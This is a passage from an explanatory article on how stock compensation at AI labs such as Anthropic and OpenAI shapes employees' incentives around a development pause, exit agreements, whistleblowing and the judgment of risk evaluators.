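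The milestones work in the opposite direction from OpenAI's old profit cap, because they make extreme growth worth more to the people the fund might help. A pause that kept the share price below $124.50 would cost the fund the $45 billion top-up as well as any growth in the value of its existing shares. Anthropic contrasts the fund with the escalating stock awards that other technology companies give their executives, but it also gave Dario and Daniela Amodei large RSU awards in 2026.

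OpenAI has published no comparable terms for donations by its staff. Giving away profit participation units presumably required the company's consent, as selling them did. The main charitable holder of OpenAI stock is the foundation that controls the company. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights, and its grants for the year came to about $41 million, or 0.025 percent of that holding (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). OpenAI's employees may care about what the foundation eventually funds, but they don't choose the recipients.

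### How a pledge changes the stake

Suppose an early Anthropic employee with $10 million in stock pledges half of it to charity with a 3-to-1 company match. The employee keeps $5 million, and the charities are due the other $5 million plus $15 million from the company. A more recent hire with the same holding pledges a quarter of it with a 1-to-1 match. That employee keeps $7.5 million, and the charities are due $5 million, half of it from the company. A pause then halves the share price before anyone has sold.

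| | No pledge | A quarter pledged at 1 to 1 | Half pledged at 3 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee's own stock | $10 million | $7.5 million | $5 million |
| Charities' stock | $0 | $5 million | $20 million |
| Employee's loss in a pause | $5 million | $3.75 million | $2.5 million |
| Charities' loss in a pause | $0 | $2.5 million | $10 million |

The pledge halves what an employee who cares only about their own money would lose in a pause, from $5 million to $2.5 million. For other employees, the loss also depends on how much they value the charities' money. Let *w* be the value an employee places on a dollar held by the charities, relative to a dollar of their own. With a 3-to-1 match, a pause costs the employee the equivalent of 2.5 + 10*w* million dollars, which is more than the original $5 million whenever *w* is above 0.25.

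The same threshold applies to the decision to pledge. The employee gives up $5 million so that charities get $20 million, which is worth doing only if *w* is above 0.25. For the recent hire, both thresholds are 0.5. So anyone who pledges because they think the money will do enough good also increases their total stake in the share price. The total stake falls only for people who pledged for some other reason, such as tax or reputation, or who have since lost interest in the charities.

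If each halving of wealth hurts equally, the pledge does not soften the loss for an employee with no other savings, because losing half of $5 million is as bad as losing half of $10 million. The charities' loss adds to the employee's.

The charities stop being exposed to a pause once they sell the shares. If a donor-advised fund sold the whole $20 million as soon as the stock arrived and bought something unrelated to AI, a later pause would cost the charities nothing and the employee $2.5 million. But some donors would rather wait for a higher price. The employee who described the pledge as binding believes that many colleagues spent the cash from earlier share sales on exercising more options so they could give more later. If so, their plans to give made them more dependent on Anthropic's growth.

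### One pledge among many

The same employee thinks their own pledge hardly changes their incentives, because colleagues have pledged far more, much of it to the same causes. Without the pledge, the employee would still have about 99 percent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Staff pledges and matches were worth $66 billion at the listing price. If a tenth of that went to causes the employee favors, those causes would get $6.6 billion, and the $20 million from the example would add only 0.3 percent.

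But this argument makes one pledge look harmless only because the incentive already existed. If a pause halved the share price, the favored causes would lose $3.3 billion even if this employee had pledged nothing or turned down stock altogether. The incentive is strongest for the people who most want to do good, and they can't remove it by changing how they are paid. It is probably weaker than the sums suggest, because people tend to care more about money they direct themselves, and the last dollars of $6.6 billion do less good than the first.

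The employee also argues that what Anthropic does matters far more to the world than the donations do. If good charities can save a life for every $5,000, halving the share price would cost the staff's charities $33 billion, enough to save 6.6 million lives. With eight billion people alive, a pause that lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.08 percentage points would save as many lives on average. Including the founders' pledges and the Public Benefit Fund raises the donated stock to $248 billion and the required reduction to about 0.3 percentage points. The true thresholds are lower because charities could not keep saving lives at $5,000 each with that much money, and counting future generations would lower them further.

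Lost donations are therefore a poor reason to oppose a pause for an altruist who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and thinks a pause would reduce it noticeably. They are a much stronger reason if the altruist expects a pause by Anthropic alone to increase the risk, or to leave it unchanged because rivals would carry on. So the disagreement is about whether a pause would reduce the risk. Donors may not weigh the question this dispassionately, and the donations could bias even an employee who never consciously thinks about them.

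### Money for safety work

Donors who plan to fund AI safety can reply that their money also reduces the risk. The field depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and has asked for more funders. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to AsiaOne. Even 5 percent of the staff pledges and matches would give AI safety another $3.3 billion.

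No public breakdown shows how much of the pledged money will go to AI safety, and a good deal may go to malaria nets or animal welfare. Kumar Garg, whose organization matches donors with scientific projects, told AsiaOne that putting philanthropic money to work is hard. Safety researchers also need time, which a pause would give them. A donor who opposes a one-year pause to protect a $3.3 billion safety budget is assuming that the half they would otherwise lose would improve safety more than the extra year would. That seems doubtful when the field would already struggle to spend the money well.

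Donors who expect a catastrophe soon have another reason to doubt the value of waiting. Suppose a donor puts the risk at 10 percent a year, and their charities will spend the $20 million in ten years. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe until then is 35 percent, so the charities can expect to spend $7 million. If a pause halved the share price but removed the risk, they would have $10 million for certain. If they planned to spend the money in five years, they could expect $11.8 million without the pause and $10 million with it, so the pause would reduce the expected amount for charity. The example unrealistically assumes that a pause would remove all the risk for a decade, but it also leaves out the lives the pause would save.

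Such a donor should also prefer money that reaches charities early. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, has made a related argument that doesn't depend on catastrophe. According to Transformer, he reasons that if a charity will receive a large amount of Anthropic money next year, a dollar is worth more to it now than it will be then. Staff who accept this should value a dollar donated after the lock-up less than a dollar donated today, which also means that a fall in the share price would do less harm to their causes.

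### Charities that depend on the share price

A charity's exposure to a pause follows the same formula as an employee's. If a group gets 60 percent of its income from gifts of Anthropic stock and a pause halves the price, it loses 30 percent of its income, unless it or its donors have already sold. If such a group called for a pause, it would be supporting a policy that would reduce its own budget.

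Reliance on donations from Anthropic's employees matters most for groups that check the company's work. Anthropic's February 2026 scaling policy recommends that outside bodies review AI developers' safety claims, and it requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy and is married to Daniela Amodei, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owned no Anthropic stock could presumably satisfy the policy while relying on donations from people who own it.

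METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It added that in practice it had generally been much stricter and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The rule as described would still allow a gift from an Anthropic engineer who has no dealings with METR, and it doesn't mention grantmakers, who could pass on money from Anthropic's staff.

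Other groups are less strict. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, accepts money from large labs. In March 2026, Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on donations from lab employees. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that the whole industry needs accountability mechanisms. Recipients could also lose public credibility even if the money never changed what they said.

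Groups that want to stop AI development may get little of this money. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient and Anthropic do have ties, since Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker that became Coefficient and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to AsiaOne, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Like a staff pledge, this removes the personal financial stake, but the amount available for giving can still depend on Anthropic's share price.

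None of this proves Elmore's complaint. A grantmaker might turn down a protest group because it doubts that protest works, and outsiders who see only the refusal can't tell the reason for it. Transformer, which reported the accusation, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

The pledges' legal form also limits how the money can be used to support a pause. US law bars 501(c)(3) charities from supporting election candidates and restricts how much they can lobby, yet a coordinated pause would probably need legislation or an international agreement. The employee who pledged half their equity has wondered whether the pledge was a mistake, because political giving might have done more good. Staff and the company can still spend other money on politics. By March 2026, employees had given $401,250 to support four politicians, three of whom Transformer links to AI safety, and Canelakes reports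 that Anthropic gave $40 million during the year to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards. These sums total less than a thousandth of the value of the staff pledges and matches at the listing price.

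## Losing equity for leaving or speaking out

Employees who want their company to pause can argue for it internally, criticize the company in public or resign. Public criticism and resignation may cost them stock. The cost of acting is whatever a person loses by speaking out or leaving, whether or not the company pauses. It is separate from pause exposure, the share of their wealth that a pause would destroy.

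For most employees, losing equity for leaving or speaking out is a more pressing worry than the fall in share price from a pause, because one person has so little influence over whether a pause happens. Suppose an employee has $10 million in vested stock, and a pause would halve the share price. If the employee's public criticism raised the chance of a pause by 0.1 percentage points, a generous estimate, the expected loss from the lower share price would be $5,000. If the criticism also carried a 20 percent risk that the company would cancel the stock, the expected loss from cancellation would be $2 million, 400 times as much.

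All shareholders would share the loss from a pause, but an employee who loses equity for leaving or speaking out bears that loss alone. The threat of losing equity can therefore silence even people whose judgment the stock hasn't affected. An employee may be convinced that a pause is necessary and accept that it would halve the share price, yet still keep quiet because nobody else would share the penalty for speaking.

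### The exit agreements at OpenAI

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than humans, both resigned. Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned", and other former employees were silent too. Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), published by the news site Vox on May 17, revealed a reason for the silence. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which at the time consisted of profit participation units (claims on OpenAI's future profits).

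A clawback cancels or takes back equity that someone has already earned. People who quit a technology company expect to lose their unvested stock but keep what has vested, much as they keep salary they have already received. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual" in Piper's second report for Vox, published on May 22.

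For that report, Piper reviewed hundreds of pages of leaked documents, including those that set up the holding company for staff units. Under those documents, departing employees lost their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, so a recruit who noticed the clause probably wouldn't have worried about it. But when employees left, the release came with a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticizing the company, and they got nothing for signing except the equity they had already earned.

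The same documents also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and decide who took part in tender offers.

OpenAI also rushed departing employees to sign. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit paperwork expired after seven days, although the holding company's terms allowed 60. One employee asked for another week to review the paperwork, and a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk millions of dollars, and most people signed.

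After one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned him that he could not sell them in any future tender offer unless he signed.

### Altman's statement and the signatures

The day after the first report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, even from people who refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

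The documents that Vox obtained complicate both accounts. Altman had signed the holding company's papers on April 10, 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page are his. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then head of personnel, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. When Piper asked how the clauses could have got into the holding company's papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

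Altman may have signed without reading closely, as chief executives often do. This is harder to believe of Kwon, because the letter he signed stated the condition in one plain sentence. Somebody at OpenAI certainly understood the provision, since the company's representatives were using it that spring to pressure people to sign.

Altman also claimed that OpenAI never took back any vested equity. That may well be true, but it does not show that the threat was harmless. If people believe the threat and nearly everyone signs, the company has almost no one to punish, so the threat can work for years without the company carrying it out.

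### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it neared building AI generally smarter than people. He refused to sign the exit agreement. After an online commenter called simeon_c proposed that AI safety funders repay some of what the refusal had cost him, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he had given up was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He confirmed that he meant 85 percent of the original total, which left the family with about 15 percent.

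He said he had wanted to remain able to criticize the company later, though he wasn't sure yet what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so refusing to sign left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI but not to reveal what he had learned there.

Another participant asked whether Kokotajlo's freedom to speak could do more good than donating the money would have. An employee who plans to donate their stock can have an altruistic reason to sign, since the charities would also lose the money if the employee refused. Someone replied that a person with a secret promise not to criticize a leading AI company should not hold a senior role in AI safety or policy, and that Kokotajlo's chance of doing such work was worth more than the money. That seems right for someone likely to take such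 a role, but it would not apply to an engineer whose opinion few people would hear.

Kokotajlo probably kept his units. On May 23, OpenAI told former staff that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). If OpenAI kept that promise, his refusal cost him far less than he had expected. But when he refused, he believed he would lose most of his family's wealth, and the same belief keeps other people quiet.

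Kokotajlo's refusal also reduced the financial risk for others who wanted to speak out, since OpenAI dropped the threat soon after the press reported it. An employee deciding alone whether to refuse has little financial reason to count this benefit, because it goes to other people. The commenter proposed repaying refusers to solve that problem. Another participant preferred to fund a lawsuit, because a court ruling could protect every former employee, and because compensating Kokotajlo would still have let OpenAI benefit from his lost equity.

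### How OpenAI released former staff

Along with its promise about vested units, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from the ones they had signed. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Senior staff are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, and they may know the most about how the company makes decisions.

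Outsiders could not easily check how many people OpenAI had released, because the agreement forbade those still bound by it to mention it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from the following weeks, suggested that some people may never have received the message releasing them, since few had confirmed it publicly. Former employees who were free of the agreement could say so in the comments, and readers could draw conclusions about those who did not.

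Piper replied in a related discussion that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone without a mutual agreement. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the release had all told her they were now free. Her evidence is stronger than the shortage of public confirmations, because most people don't want to join a public dispute with a former employer. Still, the post's concern about people in policy and testing jobs was reasonable, because a hidden promise not to criticize OpenAI could matter a great deal in those jobs.

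### Control over when people can sell

OpenAI kept its power over tender offers after it gave up clawbacks. Staff had little prospect of collecting any profits and no public market for their units, so a former employee excluded from every tender offer would have owned valuable units but been unable to use them to pay for a house or a lawyer.

Former employees who are excluded from tender offers can lose a lot even if the company cancels none of their equity. Suppose one has $5 million in units and must wait five years for a stock market listing. The unit price stays the same, there is a 20 percent chance that the company fails first, and the former employee values money 10 percent less for each year of delay. The units are then worth about $2.5 million to them today, half the official value.

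Someone excluded from the first sale might have made far more by selling in the last, because OpenAI's valuation rose from about $86 billion in early 2024 to $852 billion in August 2026. But nobody could count on that rise in 2024, and a person who has just quit may need cash soon.

Excluding critics from tender offers also keeps their wealth tied to the company, so they could lose more from a pause they support than loyal staff would. A former employee with 85 percent of their wealth in units they can't sell would lose more than 40 percent of that wealth if a pause halved the price. A colleague who stayed and sold at every opportunity would lose much less.

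CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that in at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million each, while former employees could sell only up to $2 million, typically months later. OpenAI planned roughly one offer a year, so a person with $10 million in units could sell them all at once while employed but would need about five years after leaving. People who had gone to competitors could not take part in the official offers and had to sell privately to OpenAI or to buyers it had approved.

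OpenAI had reasons to hold separate sales for current and former staff. It had to give every seller in an offer the same information. This had included unannounced terms of its dealings with Microsoft, which it would not want a competitor's employee to read. It also wanted to avoid delaying sales for current staff. Neither reason explains why one group could sell five times as much as the other.

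Former employees could take part in tender offers only if they complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". A vague condition like this can discourage more criticism than a precise one, because people who don't know which remarks would exclude them from a sale may avoid criticism altogether. One former employee asked OpenAI in late May whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers, and under what circumstances. He had received no answer when he spoke to CNBC.

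OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered all eligible former staff the same price "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". Even if that was accurate, OpenAI had told at least one person in writing that he would be ineligible unless he signed, and he could hardly have known that the company might not follow through.

Former staff also feared that OpenAI could force them to sell their units for cash at "fair market value". They had filed tax forms valuing the units at $0 when they received them, and some asked whether the company could now pay them nothing. But a claim only on future growth can be worth nothing for tax purposes on the day of the grant and a great deal several years later. OpenAI replied that it had never bought back anyone's equity for $0.

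Later that month, OpenAI changed most of these rules, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported on June 24.

| | Earlier rules | Rules from June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit for current staff | $10 million in at least two offers | Same limit for all sellers |
| Limit for former staff | $2 million in at least two offers | Same limit for all sellers |
| Former staff at competitors | Private sales only | Treated like other former staff |
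| Forced sale at "fair market value" | At OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI will not enforce it |
| More shares offered than buyers want | — | Current staff sell first |
| Donating units to charity | Probably current staff only | Not addressed |

OpenAI seems to have kept to the new rules. Fortune (2024) noted that Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark could sell any OpenAI shares they still had in the late-2024 sale to SoftBank, although they ran one of OpenAI's main competitors. Former employees also took part in the October 2025 sale and the August 2026 buyback. The priority for current staff probably made no difference in the October sale, because people offered far fewer shares than OpenAI had authorized.

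But a former employee can remain financially tied to OpenAI without any threat. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left in July 2026 after eight months, holding about $700,000 in vested shares. In *I'm just stuck* (Roytburg, 2026), he said he could not legally sell them until the company had gone public and the lock-up period had ended. He called the shares a "huge proportion" of his net worth and said he was stressing about what would happen to them.

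The day after leaving, Ho still posted that the leading labs were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. So some people speak out despite holding stock they can't sell. But he was criticizing valuations, not safety, and a warning that led to a pause might have cost him much more.

### Anthropic's non-disparagement terms

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, though without threatening anyone's vested stock. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in mid-2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had been removing them since June 1 because it decided that using them routinely conflicted with its mission.

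Severance is extra pay for departing staff, usually those dismissed or laid off, and is often worth a few weeks' or months' salary. Someone who turned down $100,000 in severance to keep the right to criticize Anthropic would still have had all their vested stock. At OpenAI, a person with $10 million in vested units risked losing 100 times as much by refusing. Refusing therefore cost far less at Anthropic, where only some departing employees faced the choice.

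The secrecy was more similar. McCandlish first wrote that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could say they had signed. A former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was not denying it had offered confidential agreements, and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one.

He also promised that Anthropic would not enforce the old agreements against people who raised safety concerns. The promise did not clearly cover other criticism, and safety concerns can be hard to separate from complaints about a company's leadership or honesty. The former employee later reported that Anthropic had released him completely, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, still honors mutual agreements.

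Anthropic announced the change weeks after the news about OpenAI, and only after outsiders had begun asking about Anthropic's agreements. It may have needed the time to review its contracts, but the delay left people believing for longer than necessary that they could not speak.

### Vesting as a penalty for quitting

Employees who leave lose their unvested equity, even without a threat or an exit agreement. An employee with $6 million in restricted stock units due to vest over the next three years would lose all of it by resigning today. If a one-year pause by their company alone cut the share price by 44 percent, they would lose about $2.6 million on these units, so resigning in protest would cost them more than twice as much as the pause they are asking for.

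Employees lose unvested stock only if they leave, so the penalty encourages unhappy staff to stay and argue from inside. That may be good if managers listen to them. It is less useful if managers have already decided, because staff then give up resignation, the most visible form of protest, to keep their stock. Employees who speak publicly risk the same loss if the company fires them for it.

New recruits are especially exposed to this loss because many companies make them wait before any stock vests. Someone who leaves one day before the wait ends gets nothing. The table shows how different waiting periods affect a $4.8 million grant that vests evenly over four years, assuming that when the wait ends, the employee receives all the stock built up during it.

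| Time at the company | No wait | Six-month wait | Twelve-month wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 6 months | $600,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| 12 months | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

When OpenAI ended its waiting period for stock vesting in December 2025, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the company wanted new employees to take more risks, Bloomberg Law reported. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had shortened its own waiting period that summer. Competition for researchers probably mattered at least as much as the stated reason, since stock that starts vesting immediately makes a job offer more attractive.

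Whatever the motive, the change reduces the financial loss from dissenting early in a job. A recruit who objects to something in the second month and loses the job now keeps two months of stock. That is a small part of the grant, and the recruit still loses the rest, but it matters most to young staff without other wealth.

In 2026, Anthropic employees still had to wait six months before any of their stock vested, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit that September, warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that he left after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) puts his time at the lab at three years, which doesn't match his account.

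Under the grant in the table, he would have received $600,000 if he had stayed at Anthropic two more months, but he would still have lost the other $4.2 million by leaving then. Most of what he gave up was therefore future stock, which anyone who resigns loses. The waiting period cost him only the stock for the months he had already worked, which he would have kept under OpenAI's rules, even though OpenAI had once threatened to cancel the vested equity of people who left.

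Coxon could easily have justified waiting. He would have reached six months in November, the month Anthropic listed, and a delay of eight or nine weeks can seem harmless to someone worried about the end of the decade. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made the loss easier to bear. A recruit with the same beliefs about AI, but with student debt and no earlier stock, might have waited.

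Coxon cited his lost stock as a reason to trust him, telling Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

### What the law protects

OpenAI's exit agreements also led to a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor protection laws. SEC rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the agency. On July 1, 2024, a letter on behalf of anonymous whistleblowers urged the SEC's chair to act on the complaint. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reports that the whistleblowers wanted the SEC to investigate the old agreements and check whether OpenAI had done enough to fix them.

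Charles Grassley, a US senator who had received a copy, wrote to Altman a month later. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, how often its employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed those disclosures. The last question would be relevant only if staff needed OpenAI's permission to go to the government.

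According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, Grassley was concerned about whistleblowers' right to be paid as well as their right to speak. The SEC can give a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in a large case, which could exceed what the whistleblower loses by coming forward. But it pays only for information about violations of securities law, so an employee who reports that a lawful new model is too dangerous to build would get nothing.

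Two newer laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, require whistleblower protections at AI companies, according to The Information. These add to general US rules against punishing people who report wrongdoing. OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have since updated their policies for handling complaints.

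SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a report. This covers many risk evaluators, who help judge whether a model is safe to build or release. Ordinary engineers do not get the same protection. The law protects reports to authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but not interviews with journalists.

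Coxon's case shows how much these laws leave out. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was warning about where the race was heading, so he had no violation to report. He lost his stock under the ordinary vesting terms when he quit, so a law against retaliation would not have given any of it back.

Company policies may go further, but it can be hard to tell how far. Anthropic treats internal reports that it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy as legally protected from retaliation. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblower policies, wanted to clarify the legal basis for this and how fully the policy covers contractors and research partners. Contractors may not own stock, but they can easily lose future contracts.

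Retaliation through a tender offer would be hard to prove. A company could cite a legal concern, a limit on the number of sellers or a change in eligibility, and the former employee would have to show that they were really excluded for criticizing the company. The case might take years, and they might be unable to sell in the meantime. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally give themselves a lot of discretion over repurchasing stock and that OpenAI was not unusual in this. Another lawyer, speaking anonymously, thought there was a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit over OpenAI's treatment of people who had joined competitors.

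Anthropic's listing reduces this danger for its former staff. Once the lock-up ends, they can sell vested shares on the stock market without the company's approval. Until OpenAI also lists, its former staff must still rely on the company to keep its 2024 promises.

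## Whether equity biases judgments about risk

Legal protection and fair exit terms help only employees who have already decided that something is wrong. Owning stock could affect employees earlier, by making a worrying test result seem less worrying to them. AI lab staff and their critics disagree about whether this happens. Almost all the hard evidence comes from accounting scandals and the 2008 banking crisis. It suggests that owning stock can keep people quiet, but is much less clear about whether it changes what they believe.

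### The argument from conflict of interest

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, made the argument in a 2024 online post and filled in a missing step (the third below) in later discussion:

1. AI companies pay their staff largely in equity, including their risk evaluators.
2. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building or releasing models.
3. People who stand to lose a lot of money tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favor.
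4. The people responsible for sounding the alarm are therefore less likely to sound it when they should.

The first claim is hardly in doubt. One reader of the post pointed to job listings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that offered safety staff equity. Another estimated that the large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. By late 2026 the median Anthropic employee held more than $10 million. The executives who make the final decision on a release also judge risk, and they usually hold the most equity.

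The financial pressure on an evaluator who holds equity depends on what they find, and is strongest for the rare finding that should stop the whole program. A long halt by one company could cut its share price sharply, but most safety findings don't lead to one. An evaluator who asks for two more weeks of testing risks little of their own money, and may even save some if the testing prevents an expensive accident.

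The third claim depends on the evidence being open to interpretation. If a model plainly helps a novice build a weapon, there is little to interpret. Scholl argues that such clear cases will be rare, because nobody can yet measure AI risk well, and that even honorable people rationalize when the facts are unclear. Insiders also seem to find the evidence unclear. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes a survey of staff at frontier AI developers in which roughly half weren't confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern.

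Biased employees don't always make a company's warning system faulty, because colleagues can correct one another, but they can't correct an error they all share. Suppose ten evaluators each estimate the chance that a new model is dangerous, and each is off by about 5 percentage points in a random direction. Averaging their estimates cuts the typical error to about 1.6 points. If owning stock also makes all ten guess 3 points too low, the average will still be about 3 points too low. A company that delays any model with an estimated risk above 10 percent would then put a true risk of 12 percent at about 9 percent, and would probably release the model.

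A warning can also fail because the company ignores it. If that is the main problem, unbiased evaluators would help less than Scholl's argument implies.

### Dishonesty, bias and appearances

People can have a conflict of interest without acting on it or doing anything wrong. Under the definition used in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a person has a conflict when they must exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and have an interest that tends to make that judgment less reliable.

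An evaluator who approves a model they believe is dangerous, to protect $10 million in stock, is making a deliberate choice, which penalties and whistleblower rewards can influence. An evaluator who sincerely but wrongly concludes that the model is safe, partly because of the stock, is biased. Threatening to punish them achieves little, since they think they are doing their job properly. Outside review might help, as would removing the stake.

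Equity also creates a problem of appearances, because outsiders who know about an evaluator's stock can't verify that the evaluator's judgment is sound, even if it is. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) objects that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent policy paper, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. A policymaker might have read the paper differently with that information. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a judgment, but it doesn't improve the judgment.

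Jacob Coxon's case shows how hard it is to look completely free of conflicts of interest. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that researchers who had earlier resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably with vested stock. Coxon left with none of his Anthropic stock, but he had OpenAI equity, so a suspicious reader could still say he stood to gain from damaging a rival. That suspicion seems weak, since a general slowdown would hurt OpenAI's stock too.

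### What employees who hold equity reply

The Anthropic employee who has pledged half of their equity to charity says the rest hardly affects their decisions. When they argue inside the company for something that would cost it money, they don't notice the stock influencing them, and they aren't sure they have ever thought about it then. They add that if money really drove their decisions, they would put far more effort into reducing their taxes.

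This employee doesn't claim to be unbiased, but thinks other pressures are much stronger than equity: their friends and colleagues, a secure and prestigious job, the pleasure of being in the know, and the fear of saying something wrong or hurtful. They think choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco shapes a person's opinions about AI at least ten times as much as equity does. On this view, critics who want better judgment should address these other pressures first.

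Another participant answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is poor evidence that it has no effect. As a rough example, someone might start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that stock affects the employee's judgment. If nine in ten affected people would fail to notice the effect, and everyone unaffected would truthfully report noticing nothing, the employee's statement lowers that chance only to 47 percent. The employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably doubt them, which was why they had also given other reasons.

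The comparison with social pressure is more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the stock is harmless. One participant drew the opposite conclusion, that staff should refuse equity and also plan for the bias that comes from spending their days with people who agree with them. The two influences are also hard to separate, because an employee's colleagues own the stock too. If owning stock makes each of 5,300 people slightly more relaxed about risk, each of them also works among thousands of colleagues with the same attitude, and will experience it as the company's culture.

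Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, grants much more of Scholl's argument. He agrees that employees with a say in trade-offs between safety and commercial success lose money when they choose safety, and could lose a great deal from a decision such as dropping out of the AI race. He thinks this is especially true of the company's leaders. He says equity can bias people's beliefs and also give them different goals, because what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world.

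He decided to take the equity anyway, at least for now and provided he stays long enough for it to vest. He says openly that he gives weight both to what he could give away and to personal reasons: security, freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, time, help for his family and perhaps the cost of raising children.

Carlsmith also doubts that refusing equity would remove the problem, since someone on a cash salary may keep quiet to protect the salary. He is unsure what rule would be best for everyone, because if safety staff took large voluntary pay cuts while other researchers kept their stock, people who care about both safety and money might choose to work on making models more capable.

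To limit the bias, he plans to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its stock fall. He will also keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and may give up the equity later. Modest spending should reduce his fear of losing money, though it won't make a larger fortune less attractive. The plan to reconsider is weaker, because he will already have owned the stock for some time when he judges whether it is distorting his judgment. A fixed rule, such as selling once his role includes approving releases, would depend less on his noticing the bias.

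### Silence and cooperation at misreporting companies

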